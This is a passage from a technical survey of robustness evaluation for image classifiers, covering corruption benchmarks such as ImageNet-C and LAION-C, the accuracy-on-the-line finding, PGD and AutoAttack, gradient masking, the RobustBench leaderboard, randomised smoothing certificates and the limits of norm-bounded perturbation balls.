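A corruption score predicts accuracy on shifted data if nobody corrects for ordinary accuracy, since better models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues cite an earlier video study by Gu and colleagues, which found correlations near 0.95 between stability across frames and accuracy under colour corruptions. The correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 with the correction and more carefully cleaned videos. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for a baseline network, but on video it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

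Single corruptions sometimes predicted robustness on real shifted data better than the average over corruptions did. Effective robustness to brightness changes, measured on the ImageNet-C files, correlated at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes barely improved its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, from −0.36 to −0.28. Other corruptions had negative correlations. For the worst video frames from ImageNet-Vid, the correlation was 0.80 for JPEG compression and −0.64 for fog, and an average over corruptions mixes the two.

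Nearly every model in the published table has an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and differences between training runs cover a good part of that range. Correlations are bound to be weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies, which is a reason to read the ImageNetV2 figures cautiously. The narrow range is still discouraging, because 86 of the models came from deliberate attempts to improve robustness.

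The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. The ResNet-152 in the table learned from 11 times as many classes as usual, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points. The gains were small for so much data. In the best case Taori and colleagues give, the loss on ImageNetV2 narrowed from 8.6 points to 7.5. The gains were also unreliable, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When the researchers trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet, ordinary and shifted accuracy fell together along the same line, and removing classes had the same effect.

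### The disagreement over renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R partly to challenge an earlier version of these findings. Their DeepAugment, combined with AugMix, cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R's renditions from 63.9% to 53.2% while leaving its error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Training with speckle noise lowered the error on renditions only to 62.1%, and pretraining on ten times as much labeled data only to 62.8%. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and report that augmentation helped on those too. They concluded that gains on synthetic benchmarks can carry over to real shifts.

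The same study also contains contrary evidence from a dataset of Google Street View shopfronts, with training images from the United States, Mexico and Canada and one test set from France. Error rates roughly doubled on the French images whichever augmentation the researchers used. Augmentations such as blurring do not reproduce the visual differences between American and French shopfronts.

In reply, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own collection. They confirmed the main result, with an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network, but they found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between corruption scores and ImageNet-R was 0.35 over all the models they compared, but 0.76 among those whose robustness training was neither adversarial nor based on extra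 data.

The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues refute the claim that robustness methods cannot help on natural shifts, but Taori and colleagues' published claim is only that there is "often little to no transfer". The groups disagree more about how useful a corruption benchmark is. Hendrycks's group thinks the results on renditions make synthetic benchmarks more credible, while Taori's group denies that an average over corruptions is a comprehensive measure of robustness. The 0.76 suggests that the score is informative when a shift mainly alters texture and fine detail, as a corruption does. This is true of renditions but not of French shopfronts, so a corruption score might help in choosing a classifier for scanned drawings but would probably help little in choosing one for a new country.

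### How far ordinary accuracy goes

If corruption scores add so little on many shifts, the obvious alternative is ordinary accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. After applying a transformation much like the log odds, they fitted a straight line to the results. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 98.4% on the WILDS satellite images and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

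On this evidence, improving ordinary accuracy is a dependable way to improve accuracy under many shifts. Miller and colleagues leave open whether it is the only way or the best one. Hendrycks and colleagues show that it is not the only way, because DeepAugment raised networks' accuracy on renditions well above the trend.

The line sometimes fails where an error would be most serious. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. A buyer who saw only the 95% could not tell how accurate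 a model would be at the new hospital. Effective robustness can't help either, because it is measured relative to the line.

On wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The line explained 88.1% of the variation among the pretrained models and 53.6% among the others. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 was another exception to the linear pattern, but fog and brightness changes on the same images were not.

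A high correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data under one shift doesn't guarantee a high correlation under another, and the correlation can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to make the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worst on shifted data. They also proved, for a simple linear classifier, how large the error on shifted data must be under given amounts of noise and irrelevant features.

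### When the training data already contain the corruptions

All the comparisons so far assume that corrupted images are new to the model. That was reasonable for networks trained only on ImageNet, but many vision models are now trained on lightly filtered web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated pictures. A web-trained model with a high ImageNet-C score may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or it may have seen similar corruptions during training.

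How much this overlap matters depends on the use of the score. A driver in fog needs the car's classifier to be accurate, whether it generalised to fog or trained on it. The score remains a valid measure of accuracy in fog so long as the model did not train on the test images themselves. But the overlap undermines the inference that a model which copes with 15 corruptions will also cope with conditions nobody tested.

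Natural-shift datasets have the same problem. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but cautioned that the extra data may include renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the gains of Instagram-trained models for this reason. ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for a model trained on cartoons as well as photographs, and a line fitted to networks trained only on photographs is a poor baseline for judging such a model.

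### LAION-C

Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions that they thought were too artificial to be common on the web. They applied each at five intensities to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images. For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory, in 11,400 trials. In each trial, the person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

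| Distortion | What it does | Best listed model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a different picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Displaces regions and colour channels | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a chequered pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% |
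| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The best model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the six best human scores averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier.

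Most of that lead comes from the last three rows, and some of it may come from an unsafe shortcut. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that models guess from whatever background is still visible, which works if, for example, boats are always on water. They also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same images, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and no model scored above about 0.45. A model can therefore be as accurate as a person and still fail where a person wouldn't expect it to.

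The claim that LAION-C is new to web-trained models rests on three pieces of evidence. The first is the search that found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the average and spread of their features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The third is that the same models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes.

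Difficulty is weak evidence here because the researchers selected for it. After early tests showed that current models handled simpler distortions well, the researchers chose distortions hard enough to challenge those models. They also set the top intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would do no better than chance. A distortion can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because it destroys most of the picture. ImageNet-A shows the risk of selecting tests for difficulty. It contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

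The feature distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, and a small share of similar training examples can be enough to lower a network's error, as Mintun and colleagues showed with impulse noise. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, and LAION could contain thousands of them without noticeably changing its average. The distance also includes any difference between undistorted ImageNet photographs and typical web images, which is unrelated to the corruptions.

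Li and colleagues showed how much training on a distortion can improve accuracy on it. When they fine-tuned a large network on over 336,000 training images with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. They ran the experiment to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, but the size of the gains also supports their criticism of ImageNet-C.

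LAION-C separates models less well than it appears to. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27% for nine models on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other benchmarks. But they evaluated the models "across all intensity levels", so the 27% probably includes differences between easy and hard images as well as between models. The average scores they list for 16 image classifiers, which range from old and weak to recent and strong, have a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

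LAION-C has also not yet passed the test that ImageNet-C largely failed. Among those 16 classifiers, the correlation between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and LAION-C accuracy is about 0.95, so most of the ranking could come from general quality. Two vision transformers with ordinary accuracies of 85.5% and 85.4% still scored 47.1% and 36.4% on LAION-C, although they differ in training data and in how finely they divide the image. LAION-C also ranks models much as ImageNet-C does. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the Kendall rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that they put a pair of models in the same order about five times in six.

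LAION-C uses distortions that nobody expects from a wildlife camera, such as mosaics and bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues offer them as a stand-in for surprises that no one can list in advance. That purpose is sensible, but whether the distortions serve it still needs evidence. The natural check would be to see whether, among models with similar ordinary accuracy, those with higher LAION-C scores do better on unaltered photographs from new cameras, countries or hospitals. The photographs would have to be recent or private enough to be missing from the models' training data.

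## How worst-case accuracy inside a norm bound is measured

Researchers measure worst-case accuracy by searching the norm ball around each image for altered copies that the model misclassifies. Even a small ball contains too many copies to try them all, so the score depends on how well they search. Corruption benchmarks and natural-shift datasets, by contrast, are fixed collections of images, so scoring a model on one takes a single pass.

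### Why tiny changes add up

The search succeeds so often because a classifier combines a very large number of pixel values. A linear classifier, the simplest example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "dog" if the total is above zero. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and the L∞ bound ε is 4/255.

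To lower the score as far as possible, an attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\frac{4}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001\approx 2.36$$

If coin tosses decide the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical movement of the score is only

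$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.006$$

Both patterns change every value by the same amount, but the attacker's pattern has about 388 times the effect. An image with a score of 1 would keep its label under practically any random pattern, while the attacker's pattern would lower its score to −1.36. The ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it would be about 55 for a 32-by-32-pixel image.

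Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers to share their weakness. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear around the original image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The linear account is incomplete because a common type of neural network is exactly linear only within small regions of image space and changes its slope between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that original images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that a network's slope changes more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example explains how small changes can add up, but the gradient at the original image becomes less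 useful as the search moves away from that image, so stronger attacks recompute the gradient as they go.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training. For an L∞ bound, each step computes

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{k}),y)\big)\Big)$$

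where $x^k$ is the image after k steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the norm ball. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the norm ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the gradient's sign matters, because an L∞ bound lets every value use its full allowance, as in the linear example.
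4. Project the result. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and count the image as a failure if any run produces a wrong answer.

For example, if a pixel value starts at 100 on a 0–255 scale and the bound is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. A step of 2 from 107 would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. A value that starts at 3 can fall only to 0, since brightness cannot be negative. With an L2 bound, the step follows the gradient's direction instead of its signs, and if the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

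PGD can stop at a local maximum, a point from which every small step lowers the loss, even though another image in the ball has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues studied this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

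The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the network with stronger methods and lowered its accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD overestimated accuracy by much more on networks whose gradients were misleading.

### What a failed attack leaves open

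Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, since anyone can run the altered image through the model. Computing exact robust accuracy is rarely possible. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that for norm balls the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

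Random trials can miss rare failures, so they cannot replace a search for the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They consider worst-case tests useful even when nobody is attacking the system, because if a determined search fails to cause an error, one is unlikely to occur by chance.

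That argument holds only if the search works, and the search can fail even when a model isn't robust. In gradient masking, the harmful changes are still in the norm ball, but the gradients no longer lead to them. The scale of a network's class scores can be enough to cause this. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. These scores convert to a probability of about 95% for that class. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 would leave every answer unchanged, but the probability would be so close to 1 that the computer would round it to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient would round to exactly zero and give PGD no direction to follow.

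Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. An attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but an attack whose loss ignores the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack than the cross-entropy one. An evaluation that relied on cross-entropy would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by almost 40 points.

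A defence's design can also mask gradients, usually unintentionally. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Some add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Others run the input through a network many times, which can make the gradient extremely small or large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on such effects. It also presented attacks that get around each kind.

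### AutoAttack

By 2020, so many defences had failed under new attacks that readers could hardly judge a new one without an independent test. Carlini and colleagues had published detailed advice on testing, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. They thought researchers needed an attack that worked without being adjusted for each new defence. The designers of a defence often adjust the attack themselves, and they have little reason to keep improving it once it fails.

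Croce and Hein's answer, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | The same search, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
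| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with large steps of 2ε to explore the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising. It then continues from the image that produced that highest loss. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and a poorly chosen size can stall the search however many steps it takes.

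The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the problem of scale. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. For scores of 1,000, 700 and 400 it is −300/600, also −0.5, so multiplying the scores no longer masks the gradient. The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen one and slightly changes the denominator. The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, compared with 54.84% and 50.47% under the best form of ordinary PGD.

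Croce and Hein included four different methods because each can fail badly on some network. Their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at a bound of 8/255 or almost exactly that, illustrate this:

| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
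| Network A | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Network B | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Network C | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Network A, the cross-entropy attack found almost no harmful changes, although one existed for every image. FAB had no effect on Network C. The combined score counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so it can be lower than the score for any single attack. For Network B it is 29.35%, almost two percentage points below the lowest single-attack score, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

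Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken far more computation. They also tested randomised classifiers, averaging 20 gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the randomness. The attacks reduced the accuracy of one of these from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

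AutoAttack remains a standard choice in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which examines how adversarial vulnerability relates to training data leakage, uses it for its fixed settings and variety of attacks. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test for new defences. It runs the same four attacks on every model, and a new defence may happen to defeat all of them.

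### Adaptive attacks and warning signs

An adaptive attack is designed or modified for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of an evaluation. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works, which is standard in computer security because designs tend to leak. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could find it by comparing observed and expected outputs.

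*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents adaptive attacks on thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers read the original work for possible weak points and built an attack around them. Several of the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but according to Croce and colleagues, many of these defences still failed. A broken evaluation doesn't prove that the underlying idea is worthless, and the paper doesn't claim that it does, but it leaves defenders to show a benefit under a strong attack.

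Some results are suspicious even without a new attack. An attacker who has the model's weights can do anything an attacker without them can, by ignoring the weights. So if an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does, the gradient-based attack must be working badly. Carlini and colleagues call this strong evidence of gradient masking, and advise comparing the two attacks on each image as well as on average.

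Network C in the table fits this pattern. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left 32.34%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack and the 52.4% originally reported. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

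Carlini and colleagues suggest further checks. Many small steps should do more damage than one large step, doubling the number of steps should make little difference, and raising ε should make the attack succeed more often. With a large enough ε, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Publishing such a series also shows how quickly accuracy falls as ε grows, which a score at a single value cannot show.

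Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write that researchers had come to treat five common signs of gradient masking as a complete test, and counted a defence as sound if it showed none of them. They argue that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into a network. Carlini and colleagues had similarly cautioned that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

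### RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, applies AutoAttack to models from many research groups under the same conditions. It accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can be expected to test properly. A classifier must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. The last two rules exclude some defences that might be sound, because no standard attack tests them reliably. A defence's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

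New entries also need a public description and a copy of the trained model. The maintainers run the tests themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. Sharing the model matters because independent testers otherwise have to rebuild it. According to Carlini and colleagues, re-implementing the defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times longer than attacking them.

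The L∞ bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a separate L2 ranking with a bound of 0.5. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower result as the "best known" robust accuracy.

On 2 April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 under L∞ was from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 59.53% robust accuracy, and the leader in early 2021 had 66.56%. The record has not improved since 2024, perhaps partly because of a lack of entries. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in this ranking, none published after 2024.

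The second-placed entry shows why the "best known" column matters. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to an already trained network that removes small variations of its internal features around their averages. On top of the leading network, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A simpler 50-step PGD test of a nearly identical version had given 78.21%. A later attack used BPDA, which runs the real operation when classifying an image but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network without the added operation. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench listed a fall from 44.78% to 42.25% on 3 April 2026, below the unmodified network's 42.66%.

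The apparent improvement came from the weakness of the standard attack, even though the leaderboard's rules are meant to prevent this. The error was about two points, far smaller than the failures of 2020, but differences between leading models are often no larger. Bunzel still describes the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%.

ImageNet scores are lower on average, even though the bound is half as large. Bunzel gives a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% for RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models under L∞. The strongest models score considerably higher. *MeanSparse* reports 61.78% for modified versions of two large networks, but using the same 50-step PGD that overstated accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a huge collection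 of web images, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points.

Scale also explains much of the progress on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how robustness depends on model size and the amount of training data, then used the estimates to choose both. The network that reached 73.71% was trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images. Better use of computation also helped. A model with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by one point with less than a third of the computation.

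These gains may not continue to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reviewing earlier results on CIFAR-10, reports a plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images within the bound also fool people. A model that changes its answer on such an image may be correct.

The loss of clean accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured in one network is typical of the leaderboard. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet under L∞. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because every network had an exact match, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar design.

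### Certificates from random noise

Certification proves that no change within a given distance of an image will make the model misclassify it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot be lower. An attack searches for a harmful change and gives an upper limit, so using both can sometimes narrow the true value to a small range. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy is between these two figures. The network's designers had reported 96.38% under their own attack.

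Exact proofs are often too expensive for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals by changing how it is used. Start with an ordinary classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often on these copies. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that g's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

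$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With more than two classes, $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, so the shorter formula still gives a valid radius, though sometimes smaller than necessary, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains.

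If σ is 0.25 and f gives the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst arrangement consistent with the 99%, all of f's other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations out in a given direction, so the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre. The image must move that far before half of the cloud has crossed and the majority answer can change. A classifier with such a boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

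Researchers have to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computes a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$ from the results. If that estimate is not above one half, the classifier abstains. The method allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. Certifying 10,000 test images therefore takes a billion runs of the network and could produce about ten false certificates.

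The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower estimate of $p_A$ is about 0.99993, so the radius is about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.74, so a certificate at this noise level and sample size cannot cover the whole L∞ ball that RobustBench searches. More noise permits a larger radius but obscures more of the image. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same answer, covering that ball would require a σ of at least 0.46, almost half the full range of brightness.

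The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a deployed system would also have to classify many noisy copies of each input. Carlini and colleagues stress that the certificate covers only images someone has certified. Users care about untested inputs, and certified accuracy on a test set is only a statistical guide to those. Because a stable answer can be wrong, certified accuracy requires both the proof and the correct label.

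Other methods build the guarantee into the network. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network cannot change by more than its input does, so a wide enough gap between the top two class scores proves robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites a network of this type with 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, trained with a million extra generated images. This figure can't be compared with the 73.71% on RobustBench unless both use the same norm and radius. As with adversarial training, each doubling of the dataset helped less than the one before.

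## What a norm bound includes and leaves out

Attack scores and certificates both describe how a model behaves inside a norm ball. The ball usually stands in for the changes that preserve an image's meaning, and sometimes for the changes an attacker could make. Both are useful only to the extent that the ball matches the changes it stands in for.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values scaled from 0 to 1, and RobustBench's ImageNet bound of 4/255. The longest change in this L∞ ball moves every value by the full 4/255, so its L2 length is

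$$\frac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1$$

Brightening the whole image by 0.1 produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. That is more than six times the norm of any perturbation in the ball, yet people would see only a slightly lighter photograph.

Moving the image sideways by one pixel is even harder to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. If the left half of the image is black and the right half is white, the shift changes one column of 224 pixels from one extreme to the other, which is 672 values across the three color channels.

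| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | Almost always |
| Whole image brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 | Yes |
| Black-and-white image shifts by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 | Yes |
| Every value in a 44-by-44-pixel patch changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.1 | Not if the patch held the object |

Enlarging the ball would include harmful changes along with the harmless ones. An L∞ ball would need a bound of 1 to include the one-pixel shift, and a ball that size contains every possible image. An L2 ball large enough to include the brightening would also include repainting the 44-by-44 patch, which could be enough to replace a small bird with a piece of fruit.

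Researchers have made such replacements in real photographs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered a picture of a tennis ball in two ways. One change was almost invisible and had an L2 length of 24.3. The other removed the ball and left a strawberry, yet it was slightly shorter, at 23.2. They admit that the example is ambiguous, because the picture contains two objects. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a less ambiguous example, in which a change of length 19 turns a goldfinch into a pineapple. At 224 by 224 pixels, none of these replacements would fit inside the 4/255 ball that RobustBench uses. They are a reason not to enlarge the ball, but they are not evidence against its current size.

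Tramèr and colleagues generalize the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people label an image differently. If the bound ε is no larger than ε*, a model can pass the test and still fail on larger changes that wouldn't change people's label. If ε is larger than ε*, a model that gives the same answer for every change within the bound must mislabel at least one image.

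A distance measure would avoid this dilemma if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with the measure and one labeled example of each class could classify any new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

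### Changes inside the ball that alter the right answer

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image that people label differently from the original, although the model's answer stays the same. If O(x) is the label people give to image x, it satisfies

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x),\qquad O(x+\delta)\neq O(x),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\leq\varepsilon$$

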